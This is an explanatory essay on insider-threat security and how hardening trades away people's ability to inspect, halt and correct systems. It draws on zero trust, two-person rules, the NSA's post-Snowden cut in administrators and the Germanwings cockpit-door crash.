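# Insider-threat security and the human ability to intervene in AI systems

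## How security reduces human access, and what a person needs in order to intervene

An insider threat is harm that an insider does with access the organisation legitimately granted. The insider can be an employee, a contractor or a program, including an AI system with its own account. Organisations reduce the danger mostly by reducing access. They remove administrator roles, automate the work those administrators did, and require approvals for the remaining work. These changes, known as hardening, reduce the number of people or programs that can reach or alter the system.

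An administrator here is anyone with privileged access who can configure, repair or stop a system. That access makes administrators dangerous, since an account that can install an update can often copy the customer database too. It also makes them the people others call when the system misbehaves. Removing the account therefore reduces the danger but also takes away their ability to help. How much ability to repair its systems an organisation gives up for a given amount of protection depends on specific design choices.

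### The vocabulary of insider security

A payroll clerk who sells the salary file that her job lets her open is a clear case of insider threat. Some official definitions, including the International Atomic Energy Agency's, cover only insiders who act with malice. Bunn and Sagan (2014) consider this too narrow in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a survey of security failures at nuclear sites, banks and intelligence agencies. One of their examples is Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control computers of the Ignalina nuclear power plant to show that its security needed work and to collect a reward. Leaving malice out of the definition also has the advantage of covering a program that misuses its account, where the question of motive may have no clear answer.

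Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, so a clerk who checks invoices can read but not edit them. Standing access is access that someone holds all the time, as an engineer does if their password opens the production database at any hour. Without it, the engineer might have to request two hours of access for each repair. Cutting standing access shortens the period in which a corrupt or careless person can do damage, but it also means that engineers must request access before they can start an emergency repair.

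Zero trust is a design in which the system checks every request against identity and policy, wherever the request comes from. An employee at headquarters must pass the same checks as one in a café. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Older networks resembled an airport, where anyone past the security checkpoint can move freely around the terminal. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. A policy engine decides whether to allow a request, a policy administrator opens or closes the connection, and an enforcement point controls access to the resource. The decision can take account of behaviour as well as identity. If someone in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, opening more than 100 can set off an alert. NIST applies these rules to "subjects",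 a term it chose to cover applications and other non-human entities as well as people. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators on a voluntary practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, which keeps the same principles.

In this design, no two resources can communicate unless the policy engine and policy administrator approve it. NIST warns that a human administrator who can edit the engine's rules can therefore disrupt the whole organisation, by mistake or on purpose. It also warns that an operational error alone could make the policy components unreachable and stop the entire enterprise from functioning. NIST suggests running copies in several places, but says this only reduces the risk. An engineer trying to repair the policy engine may need the engine's approval to connect to it. The usual remedy is out-of-band access, a route that does not depend on the system's own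 network or login service, such as a cable plugged directly into the machine.

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together, as when a bank vault opens only for two managers at once. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for organisations to choose from, lists this as dual authorisation and advises rotating the duty to reduce the chance of collusion. Emergency access, often called "break glass", lets someone bypass normal access limits in a crisis and logs what they do. For example, a nurse might open the record of an unconscious patient from another ward, and someone would review the log afterwards. The NIST catalogue calls this an audited override and leaves each organisation to define in advance when it is justified and which roles may use it. This preparation is easy to neglect, but without it the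 override won't be available in a crisis.

### Inspecting, halting and correcting

Intervention in a running system covers three separate powers. Inspecting means reading the system's logs, settings and data to see what it is doing. Halting means stopping all or part of it. Correcting means changing it so that it works properly again. People often have one of these powers without the others. For example, an auditor may be able to read every log but be unable to stop anything, and a machine operator can press the emergency stop on equipment whose software she has never seen.

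Hardening can remove any of the three, sometimes one that its designers did not mean to remove. One control in the NIST catalogue blocks access to security-relevant information, including firewall rules, access lists and the settings of security services, except while the system is offline in a secure state. This is reasonable, because someone who can read the filtering rules can look for gaps in them. But an engineer trying to work out why a live system is refusing legitimate traffic would want to read the same rules, and under this control she has to take the system offline first.

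To use any power to intervene, a person needs to know that something is wrong and have the authority to act. She also needs credentials that the system accepts, a working way to present them, the skill to intervene, and enough time to do so before the harm is complete. If any one of these is missing, the others are of little use.

The powers to inspect, halt and correct a system have different requirements. Inspection requires credentials to read and the skill to interpret, and it is often how someone first learns that something is wrong. Halting usually requires the least skill and has the tightest deadline. Correction is the most demanding, since it requires permission to change the system, an understanding of why it failed and some confidence that the fix won't make things worse. An organisation can therefore lose the ability to correct a system long before it loses the ability to switch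 it off.

Physical security has good examples of people who had almost everything they needed to intervene. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fencing at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several intrusion detectors on the way. As Bunn and Sagan recount, a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as its predecessor, and the cameras guards used to check alarms had been broken for months. Heavily armed guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall and took it for construction work. The guards had authority, weapons, a route and time, but they didn't know anything was wrong, partly because the false alarms and broken cameras had made them used to ignoring warnings.

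Before Major Nidal Hasan shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, the San Diego office of an FBI-managed terrorism task force had obtained emails between him and a foreign terrorist. The office wanted an investigation but lacked authority over the case. The Washington office had jurisdiction and gave the matter a lower priority. Because of poor information systems and a misunderstanding, each office believed the other was monitoring Hasan's later messages.

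People can also lose the skills they need to intervene, and this loss is harder to notice. In 2010 the Japanese prefecture of Niigata planned a drill for an earthquake combined with a nuclear accident. The national nuclear safety agency advised that this would alarm residents, so the prefecture rehearsed for heavy snow instead. The Fukushima accident happened in March 2011. Bunn and Sagan use the case to argue that organisations neglect mitigation when they rely entirely on prevention. The same concern applies to automated administration, where the staff who would have to take over in a crisis no longer get practice from routine work.

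### How many custodians, and how many approvals

Some simple arithmetic helps to separate two choices that organisations tend to make together. Suppose that *n* custodians hold the power to act on a system and that *k* of them must act together. Each custodian has a 0.001 chance of being corrupt in a given year and a 0.6 chance of being reachable in time when an emergency arises. Suppose also that all of these chances are independent. The numbers are invented for illustration. Abuse becomes possible when at least *k* custodians are corrupt, and intervention fails when fewer than *k* are reachable:

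$$P(\text{abuse}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.001^{j}\, 0.999^{\,n-j}$$

$$P(\text{failure to intervene}) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.6^{j}\, 0.4^{\,n-j}$$

When one person can act alone, these reduce to $1 - 0.999^{n}$ and $0.4^{n}$.

| Custodians (*n*) | Must act together (*k*) | Abuse possible, per year | Failure to intervene, per emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2% | about 1 in 90 million |
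| 3 | 1 | 0.3% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0003% | 35% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.003% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.02% | about 1 in 3 million |

Suppose an organisation has twenty administrators, any of whom can act alone, and decides that a 2% annual chance of abuse is too high. If it cuts the number to three, the chance of abuse falls to 0.3%, but nobody is available in about one emergency in sixteen. If it then requires two of the three to act together, the chance of abuse falls almost to zero, but fewer than two are available in more than a third of emergencies.

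Keeping all twenty people and requiring two of them to agree works much better. The risk of abuse is 0.02%, about sixteen times lower than with three people acting alone, and the risk of failing to intervene is negligible. Even eight custodians under a two-person rule do better on both measures than three acting alone. The number of people who hold a power and the number who must agree to use it can be set separately. Reducing the number of holders lowers the risk of abuse roughly in proportion, but exponentially raises the risk that nobody is available. Requiring another approval lowers the risk of abuse by a far larger factor and reduces availability only slightly, as long as the pool is large.

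Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, made the same observation about guards at nuclear plants. A small force may not have enough people to operate a two-person rule at all, whereas a larger one can make sure that nobody is ever alone in a place where a single insider could cause a catastrophe. (Russia's nuclear-weapons guards, he notes, use a three-man rule.)

The two risk columns have different units, so nobody can add them. A system with three custodians, a two-person rule and one emergency a decade would leave people locked out about once in 28 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens during the lockout.

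### When custodians fail together

The assumption of independence does most of the work in that table, and it is also the weakest part of it. Start with reachability. All twenty custodians probably sign in through the same login service. Suppose that in 1% of emergencies that service is down, perhaps because its failure is the emergency. The chance of failing to intervene then becomes

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times P(\text{failure to intervene}).$$

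The risk is 1% with twenty custodians and still 1% with two hundred, because extra staff can't prevent the shared failure. That is more than 29,000 times the one-in-three-million figure in the table, and the only way to reduce it is to give some custodians a route that doesn't pass through the shared service. With three custodians and a two-person rule, the shared failure raises the risk only from 35% to 36%. Out-of-band access therefore matters most to organisations that already have enough custodians.

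Corruption isn't independent either. If it were, a group of twenty custodians would have two or more corrupt members in only about 1% of the years in which it had any. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider crimes in which about 10% were conspiracies. The comparison is loose, because a database of crimes doesn't sample groups of custodians, and jobs that need two people attract pairs. Still, suppose that in one of every ten years with a corrupt custodian, two custodians work together. With twenty custodians and a two-person rule, the chance of abuse is then about 0.2% a year, ten times the figure in the table. With three custodians it is about 0.03%, a hundred times the figure in the table. A two-person rule would still be well worth having, but it would cut abuse by a factor of ten, rather than the hundred or thousand expected if corruption were independent.

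Coercion can produce the same correlation without any disloyalty. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only when two managers worked together. The thieves kidnapped both managers' families to force the two to cooperate. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. An attacker who knows about a two-person rule will target both people. Choosing the pair at random from a large pool makes this harder, because the attacker doesn't know whom to threaten, which is another reason to keep *n* high.

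The two-person rule also cannot protect a secret that one person can already read, because it governs actions such as running a command or changing a setting. NIST acknowledges a similar limit in zero trust. A malicious insider in human resources, with valid credentials and a company laptop, may still be able to open the employee database because the policy permits it. Under what NIST calls discretionary control, anyone who can read information may pass it on to others. Mandatory control forbids that, but only inside the system, and a person can always write something down or remember it. Edward Snowden obtained the US National Security Agency files he leaked in 2013 by reading and copying, which are hard to put under dual control.

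In the calculation, if twenty people can each read a secret alone, there is a 2% chance each year that at least one of them is corrupt, however many approvals the organisation requires for changes. Secrecy is therefore a reason to give fewer people access. This is where security conflicts most sharply with intervention, because inspecting a system generally means reading what is in it.

### Sagan's argument that more guards can mean less security

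A bigger pool of custodians may improve availability, but adding people can also increase security risks. The best-known argument against adding people comes from nuclear security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts told the US Congress that nuclear facilities needed more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. He gave three mechanisms, each of which applies with little change to custodians of a computer system.

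The most important is the common-mode error, a single fault that takes out every component together. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his illustration from aviation. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others fail, but it is also one more engine that can catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Sagan supposes that 40% of engine failures are of this catastrophic kind. Add, for the sake of a worked example, a 1% chance that any given engine fails, and an aircraft that can fly on a single engine. The chance of losing the aircraft is 1% with one engine and 0.8% with two. With three it rises to 1.2%, and with four to 1.6%. Past two engines, each addition makes the aircraft less safe. (Boeing, he reports, used an analysis of this sort in settling on two engines for the 777.)

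In a guard force, the equivalent of the engine fire is a guard who joins the attackers. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. They also describe the assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in October 1984. After her government's assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials added security at her residence to protect her from outside attackers. Two of her own guards killed her, one a long-standing favourite and the other a recent addition to the detail. The abuse column in the custodian table represents this risk, which grows with *n*, so twenty people acting alone are riskier than three.

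Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people put in less effort because they expect others to take up the slack. Guards can shirk in this way because, unlike redundant engines, they know about one another. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short formal paper that builds on Sagan, shows that free-riding alone can make a system with more redundancy less reliable. Shirking can weaken a two-person rule in two ways. Each approver may check a request less carefully because they trust the other's judgement, so two signatures amount to less than two full checks. And when an alarm goes off at night, each of twenty custodians may assume that someone else has answered the phone.

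The second effect would have to cut individual reachability from 60% to about 13% before twenty custodians, any of whom can act alone, did no better than three who are each still reachable 60% of the time. That is a steep fall, but it may be possible when nobody in particular is responsible. Having a named person on call would do a good deal to prevent it.

The third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take larger risks. Sagan interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example. The joint that failed had two rubber seals, one as a backup for the other. The night before the launch, four managers at the manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the backup. But cold weather weakened both seals. An organisation with a two-person rule might similarly grant more dangerous powers, or vet custodians less carefully,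 because it assumes nobody can act alone.

In a 2004 reply, Bunn accepted that guards are not independent but questioned how strong the effects are. In Sagan's shirking example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, its effectiveness is $1-(1-e)^n$, where *e* is the effectiveness of each guard and *n* is the number of guards. That gives 75% for one guard, a peak of 84% for two, and zero for six. Bunn instead multiplied individual effectiveness by 0.85 for each additional guard. The force then peaks at around 92% and never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond any force size he plotted. Bunn thought the multiplicative version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, but he noted that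 no public data could establish the shape of the curve. He also worried that rushed hiring tends to mean weaker background checks and less training, and that existing guards get tired when they work longer hours. In the custodian calculation, a rushed increase in *n* can therefore raise each person's chance of being corrupt and lower the chance that they respond well.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates the three mechanisms in a security force that hires whenever the public feels unsafe. With insider infiltration included, security at first improved and then declined before reaching the desired level, because the number of guards grew while the ability to supervise them stayed fixed. Shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the system in a state where infiltration could easily cause one. These results follow from the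 model's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about real guard forces. The most useful point seems to be that adding custodians is safe to the extent that someone checks what they do, which includes reading the logs of their actions.

Security can also defeat itself by getting in the way of work. The design researcher Don Norman (2004) added this problem to Sagan's list in *With safety and security, more can be less*, observing that the most dedicated workers are the ones who defeat such safeguards. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write long passwords on notes. Where hardening has removed official ways of repairing a system, conscientious engineers seem likely to keep unofficial ones, such as a shared password or a forgotten account. These may well rescue the system in an emergency, but they leave no reliable record of who used them, and an attacker can find them too.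 Official emergency access, if logged, allows the same repairs and at least shows who made them.

### One person to stop, two to change

The calculation so far has used a single value of *k* for every action, but an organisation can let any one custodian stop a system while requiring two to restart or change it. With eight custodians and the same invented probabilities, the chance that nobody is available to stop the system is about 0.07% per emergency, and the chance that corrupt custodians could change it is 0.003% a year. Requiring two custodians for every action would give the same protection against harmful changes but would fail to stop the system thirteen times as often.

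NIST's guidance somewhat supports exempting urgent actions from two-person control. Under an earlier wording, which Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces, organisations do not require dual authorisation when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. Under NIST's softer current wording, organisations should consider the risk of requiring two people in such situations. Neither version specifically mentions stopping a system, but halting is usually the intervention with the least time available, so it is the natural candidate for an exemption.

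The drawback of this arrangement is that one insider can cause an outage. The chance that at least one custodian is corrupt is 0.8% a year with eight custodians and 2% with twenty. These figures leave out honest mistakes and stolen credentials, both of which may well be more common than corruption. Insiders do try to put equipment out of service. In 2012 someone apparently put engine coolant into the oil system of a diesel generator at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, which would have made the generator fail if the plant had lost outside power. A saboteur can also stop the system again each time two colleagues restart it, so the arrangement works only if somebody can quickly revoke the saboteur's access. Revocation may take longer than expected. NIST notes that after an administrator removes a user from an authorised group, the user may keep access to a file until they next try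 to open it.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrongful stop would do. An online shop would lose some sales, and restarting it would end most of the damage. A leaked secret cannot be taken back, which is a good reason to give out the power to halt a system more freely than the power to read its data. But this argument holds only if the system is safe when stopped. A nuclear reactor needs its cooling pumps even after it shuts down, so an insider who can stop the pumps without anyone else's approval can sabotage the plant. For equipment like that, the power given to a single person should be to move the system into a known safe state, which may mean keeping parts of it running.

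## The NSA's plan to remove administrators after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks. In August 2013, its director said it would eliminate about 90% of its system administrators, two months after Edward Snowden, a contractor who had been one, gave the agency's secrets to journalists. Auditors later examined part of the agency's response, so the case offers some evidence of how hard it is to remove privileged access and keep it from being restored.

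### What the administrator's role added

Edward Snowden worked for Dell as a contract administrator at NSA sites. From 2012 he was in Hawaii, where his job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers. He removed about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Defense Department Inspector General, but the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) dates his first mass downloads to July 2012. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than a tenth of one percent of the documents officials believe he took.

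Administrators could also do damage by mistake. According to the House committee, in June 2012 Snowden installed a patch meant to fix a vulnerability in a group of servers. The servers crashed, and several NSA sites lost access to the network.

Wittes and Chesney (2013), in *Lawfare Podcast Episode #54*, interviewed the NSA's technology director, Lonny Anderson, about how Snowden had taken the documents. His answers complicate the case for cutting administrators. According to SBS's *Comment*, a reprinted *Foreign Policy* article, Anderson said that Snowden's top-secret clearance had given him access to "the lion's share" of the documents. His administrator privileges gave him access to only a small additional portion, but they also let him take data off the network, which an ordinary user could not have done.

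The article concludes that thousands of people with the same clearance could have done what Snowden did. That seems too strong, since by Anderson's account most of them could read the documents but could not easily remove them. Still, cutting the number of administrators would not have reduced the number of people who could read the documents. In March 2013 Snowden moved to an analyst's job with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which gave him access to more documents.

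### Alexander's case for automation

On 17 June 2013, White House officials asked Anderson whether the NSA had another Snowden, and he said he didn't know. Anderson later recalled in *NSA Implementing Fix To Prevent Snowden-Like Security Breach* (Welna, 2014) that its director, General Keith Alexander, told him to "lock it down".

Alexander testified to Congress the next day. The House Intelligence Committee's transcript, *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing*, quotes him describing an administrator as someone who helps to run a network and "set the conditions, the auditing and stuff". The administrators whose access worried him therefore also set up the records that might reveal misuse. He promised a two-person rule for them. The Washington Times (2013) reported from the same hearing that the agency had about 1,000 administrators, most of them contractors. Alexander testified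 that this was because the agency had outsourced its computing infrastructure about 14 years before, according to DVIDS's *NSA Director*.

Alexander announced the 90% cut on 8 August 2013, at a cybersecurity conference in New York. He said people had been transferring data, securing networks and "doing things that machines are probably better at doing", according to The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes* (2013). Automating the work, he said, would make the networks faster and easier to defend. The agency said these efforts had begun before the leaks and had since sped up. Alexander also said that people who have access to data as part of their mission "can cause huge damage" if they misuse it, according to Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers*. He gave few details of the replacement beyond calling it a "thin virtual cloud structure". In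 2013 this meant conventional automation, not the AI agents that can now do some of an administrator's work.

In *Protecting Against Leakers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier approved of the plan, though he thought Alexander was acting too late. He argued that the best defence is to limit the number of people an organisation has to trust. He estimated that one alternative, two-person control, can double spending on staff.

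With the custodian calculation's invented 0.1% annual chance that any one person is corrupt, a group of 1,000 administrators would include at least one corrupt member in 63% of years, and a group of 100 in 9.5%. But the smaller group might leave too few people to handle an emergency in a particular system. Alexander told Congress that the 1,000 worked in NSA complexes around the world and had their authority only "in certain sections". Suppose that ten of them can repair a particular system and the cut leaves one. If each is reachable 60% of the time, the chance that nobody can respond rises from about 1 in 9,500 to 40%. Automation would have to prevent or fix most emergencies to make up the difference.

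### What the auditors found

Alexander announced the 90% cut, and the NSA's wider response was a programme called Secure-the-Net. It began in June 2013 and grew to 40 initiatives. Two years later the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of them.

Congress wanted this checked. The Defense Department Inspector General issued the resulting audit, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (report DODIG-2016-129), in 2016. A redacted version became public in June 2017 after the *New York Times* sued for it (Kahn, 2017, *New York Times Publishes Declassified Report on Post-Snowden Reforms*).

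The auditors worked from January to July 2016. They picked seven of the 40 initiatives, all about privileged access, because they judged the risks there to be higher. They visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas centre, its Utah data centre and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. At these four sites, they read policies, interviewed managers and privileged users, and tried to get into server racks. They didn't choose the sites at random, so the results may not apply to the whole agency.

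| Initiative | What the auditors concluded |
|---|---|
| Design a new model of system administration | Implemented, with tiers of access that depend on a person's tasks |
| Count system administrators and withdraw access they don't need | Implemented |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Require administrators to prove their identity in two ways | Partly implemented, with some high-risk administrators left out |
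| Monitor privileged users with software | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effectively implemented |

Data transfer agents are people with permission to move data on removable media such as USB drives.

Before the breach, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. It had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which officials said they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. Between July and September 2013, the agency withdrew privileged access from some users and made them reapply by email with a justification. The deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the agency had withdrawn the access "arbitrarily". The agency recorded the reduction as complete in July, when people had only just started to reapply. The number of privileged users then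 rose steadily through May 2016, when the auditors' timeline ends.

The NSA also kept its list of data transfer agents by hand, and the file had become corrupted in the months before the breach. In January 2014 the agency made all the agents reapply. It then compared the number of requests with an earlier estimate that it couldn't support, found the new number lower, and declared the initiative finished. Over the next twelve months the number of agents rose. The deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the aim had been to identify and vet the agents, despite the initiative's title. A verified list is useful even if it doesn't get shorter, because an agency can't withdraw access it doesn't know about.

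Monitoring lets an agency watch administrators without removing them. The former NSA technical director Bill Binney told Welna that in the early 1990s he had proposed software to record every keystroke, and that colleagues had rejected it as too intrusive. Anderson doubted that it would have stopped Snowden. By 2016 the agency had monitoring software, but it did not cover everything privileged users did. The gap seems to have lasted. The Defense Department Inspector General's follow-up audit, *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), recommends in one of its few legible passages working out how to monitor devices "where user activity monitoring is not being conducted".

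### Whether the 90% cut happened

Alexander promised to cut system administrators, but the audit found a rise in privileged users, a wider group that also includes network administrators and people who look after standalone machines. The number of system administrators could have fallen even as the wider group grew, for instance if automation replaced some of them while more specialists got privileged access to their own equipment. The audit therefore doesn't show that Alexander's plan failed.

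The public version of the audit doesn't show that the plan succeeded either. The auditors confirmed that the NSA had counted its administrators and withdrawn unneeded access, but the public version gives no figure for how many remained. FCW's *Watchdog*, a news report on the audit, says that the agency "culled" its administrators, which goes further than the auditors' findings. The redactions also hide the totals for privileged users, so outsiders can tell that the number rose after people began to reapply, but not whether it was higher or lower by 2016 than before Snowden.

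Anderson said in December 2013 that the NSA had cut the number of people with privileged access by 30%, much less than 90%. This figure is the closest thing to a measured result, and it may well have been right at the time, but it is hard to check because the agency could not give the auditors records of the totals before and after its purge. Congress later directed the Director of National Intelligence to try to reduce the number of top-tier administrators across the intelligence agencies, which suggests that legislators still thought there were too many.

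The audits, the House review and Anderson's interviews do not establish that the NSA carried out the 90% cut, nor do they report any outage or failed repair caused by a shortage of administrators. An intelligence agency might keep such a failure secret, but that possibility is not evidence that one occurred. Anderson gave the strongest warning about operations when he told Welna in 2014 that having staff continuously watch one another would "bring the agency to its knees". He was explaining why the NSA did not do this. It was instead introducing a rule that one person must issue the key to an equipment rack and another must be called before anyone changes the operating software. He said the rule was not yet fully in place.

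### Why privileged access grew again

An obvious explanation for the rise is that the work required the access. The NSA suggested as much in its reply to the auditors, saying that "mission requirements shift daily as a result of world events" and that its systems, and the knowledgeable people who administer them, had to adapt. It also cited policy changes that favoured sharing information between agencies. Schneier writes that strict limits on access can hamper employees in organisations generally, because their needs keep changing. The people who regained access had at least written down a reason for having it.

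The auditors blamed management, finding that the NSA had no overall strategy for the programme, had kept poor records and had not decided in advance how it would measure success. The agency did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, almost three years after starting the initiatives. Its chief information officer asked the auditors to soften their criticism, explaining that the approach had been "tactical and reactionary" because the danger was urgent. The auditors accepted this account but kept the criticism.

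Both explanations can be true, because people may request access out of real need and managers may still fail to withdraw it when that need ends. Suppose an agency approves ten justified requests a month, and each person needs access for ten months. The work then requires about 100 privileged users at any time. If nobody withdraws access, the agency will have 360 privileged users after three years, 260 of whom no longer need their access.

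The auditors seem to have seen something like this, because they recommended that the people who approve requests follow consistent procedures and that the NSA periodically check how many privileged users its missions required. The most innocent explanation, that former users were getting their old access back, can't account for the whole rise in privileged users, because reapplication ended in September 2013 and the rise went on for more than two years.

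The public evidence better supports the auditors' explanation. They cited the missing spreadsheet and the missing plan, whereas the NSA described changing needs in general terms. The public version of the audit has no figures for refused requests or unused privileges, which would show how much of the growth was necessary. The NSA case therefore doesn't prove that access always returns because systems can't run without it.

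### Insider threat or whistleblower

The House committee treats Snowden as an insider threat and says he "was not a whistleblower" because the law protects disclosures to oversight officials, not to the press. It found no evidence that he had raised concerns about surveillance through official channels, but Snowden told the European Parliament that he had reported such concerns to more than ten officials. The committee did not interview him, and it relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with his NSA colleagues. The Century Foundation published a rebuttal calling the committee's summary "aggressively dishonest".

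Others call Snowden a whistleblower because of what he revealed. Critics quoted by Common Dreams (2013) saw the 90% cut in administrators as an attempt to remove human conscience from the agency. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said that "people have a conscience" and come forward when they see something wrong.

The two descriptions can both be true, since an insider can harm an organisation by exposing its wrongdoing. If Snowden was only a threat, removing administrators leaves fewer people who might do what he did. But if he was a whistleblower, administrators, like staff at AI companies, are also people who may notice that their own organisation is misbehaving. Removing administrators then deprives the public of a form of inspection that no manager would have approved.

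The plan may be less harmful than the critics feared. If Anderson is right that most of the documents were open to anyone with Snowden's clearance, a 90% cut in administrators would have left most potential whistleblowers in their jobs. They would have found it harder to take proof out of the agency, so they would have relied more on official channels. Snowden argued that he would have faced retaliation for using those channels. The committee replied that Defense Department rules protected him, although it acknowledged that the main whistleblower law for intelligence contractors did not explicitly prohibit reprisals.

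## Germanwings Flight 9525 and the reinforced cockpit door

The NSA could try to reduce the number of people it had to trust, but an airline can't do without pilots. On many flights, one pilot is alone at the controls for a few minutes while the other uses the toilet. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The fullest account is *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

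Regulators and airlines had reinforced the cockpit door to keep hijackers out. The co-pilot, an insider, used it to lock out the captain, the one colleague in a position to stop him.

### How the lock worked

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, a US government team that included aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants agreed that cockpit doors needed strengthening at once. The team judged the safety risks of a stronger door to be small compared with the risk of another hijacking. International rules now require large passenger aircraft to have a cockpit door that resists forced entry, small-arms fire and grenade shrapnel, and that pilots can lock and unlock from either seat.

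The rule-makers foresaw one case in which people outside the cockpit would need to get in, if the pilots fell unconscious, so US and European rules require a means of emergency access.

On the Germanwings aircraft, an Airbus A320, a crew member who wanted to enter the cockpit typed a code on a keypad outside the door. The normal code only sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. The pilots could see the person outside on camera and hold a switch at UNLOCK to let them in. If the pilots did nothing, the door stayed locked.

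A second code, for emergencies, sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds and then unlocked the door for five seconds if nobody in the cockpit responded. But a pilot could cancel the request by moving the switch to LOCK, which also disabled the keypad for five minutes. Moving the switch to LOCK again started another five minutes.

The 15-second delay gave conscious pilots time to refuse entry, so they could keep out a hijacker who had forced the code out of a flight attendant. If the pilots were unconscious, no one would refuse, and their colleagues could get in. The design relied on pilots refusing entry only when they had a good reason.

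### The flight

BEA reconstructed the sequence from the cockpit voice recorder, the flight data recorder and radio recordings.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:30:24 | The captain leaves the cockpit |
| 9:30:53 | The co-pilot changes the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting available |
| 9:33:47 | A controller in Marseille asks the crew about their altitude and gets no answer |
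| 9:34:31 | Someone requests entry and the buzzer sounds for one second |
| 9:35:04 | The first of four interphone calls from the cabin |
| 9:35:32 | Knocking on the door begins |
| 9:37:13 | A muffled voice asks for the door to be opened |
| 9:39:30 | The first of five violent blows on the door |
| 9:40:41 | The ground-proximity warning sounds |
| 9:41:06 | The aircraft hits the mountainside |

The co-pilot ordered the descent 29 seconds after the captain left. A request to enter the cockpit, presumably from the captain, came about four minutes after he left and six and a half minutes before the impact. The captain had the authority to take over the aircraft, the skill to fly it and probably enough time, but he could not intervene because the co-pilot kept him locked out of the cockpit.

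It isn't clear whether anyone tried the emergency code. The entry buzzer sounded only once during the descent, for one second, which matches the normal code. Perhaps nobody entered the emergency code, or the co-pilot had already disabled the keypad. If he had pressed LOCK only once, when the buzzer sounded, the keypad would have started working again 95 seconds before the impact, but he could then have denied entry again.

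People on the ground were even less able to help. Marseille controllers called the aircraft eleven times on three frequencies. The aircraft was transmitting its selected altitude, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it, so they couldn't see that someone had set the autopilot to 100 feet. For the same reason, they had not seen the co-pilot select 100 feet several times on the outbound flight that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit. The aircraft was already descending on a controller's instructions, so these selections did not change its path. BEA thought they might have been a rehearsal. Even with a display that showed the setting, controllers would have had no way to correct it.

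### Why the investigators left the lock unchanged

BEA made eleven recommendations about pilots' medical care and the pressures that lead pilots to hide illness, and none about the cockpit door. A doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot two weeks before the crash, but neither the co-pilot nor any doctor told the aviation authorities.

BEA argues for keeping the lock on the grounds that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides". If someone outside can override a refusal to open the door, a hijacker may be able to do so too, but if nobody can, a pilot inside can shut out everyone else. BEA considers attacks by outsiders the greater threat, so it favors giving the person inside final control of the lock.

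An incident on a JetBlue flight from New York to Las Vegas in 2012 supports the first part. The captain began to talk incoherently about religion, told his first officer that they weren't going to Las Vegas and left the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain travelling as a passenger. When the flight's captain ran back and tried to enter his code, the door kept him out, and passengers held him down until the aircraft landed in Texas. A lock that always admitted the captain could have been disastrous on this flight, although it would have helped on the Germanwings one.

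The second part is harder to assess, because BEA gave no probabilities. The insider threat was certainly real before 2015. In November 2013 the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight waited until his co-pilot had gone to the toilet, then set the autopilot to descend to the ground while someone knocked and called outside the cockpit. The crash killed 33 people. The LAM and Germanwings crashes killed 183 people in total, and in both the cockpit door kept the other pilot out. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000, but nobody knows how many hijackings the stronger doors have since prevented. BEA's ranking of the two threats is therefore a judgement, though it may well be right.

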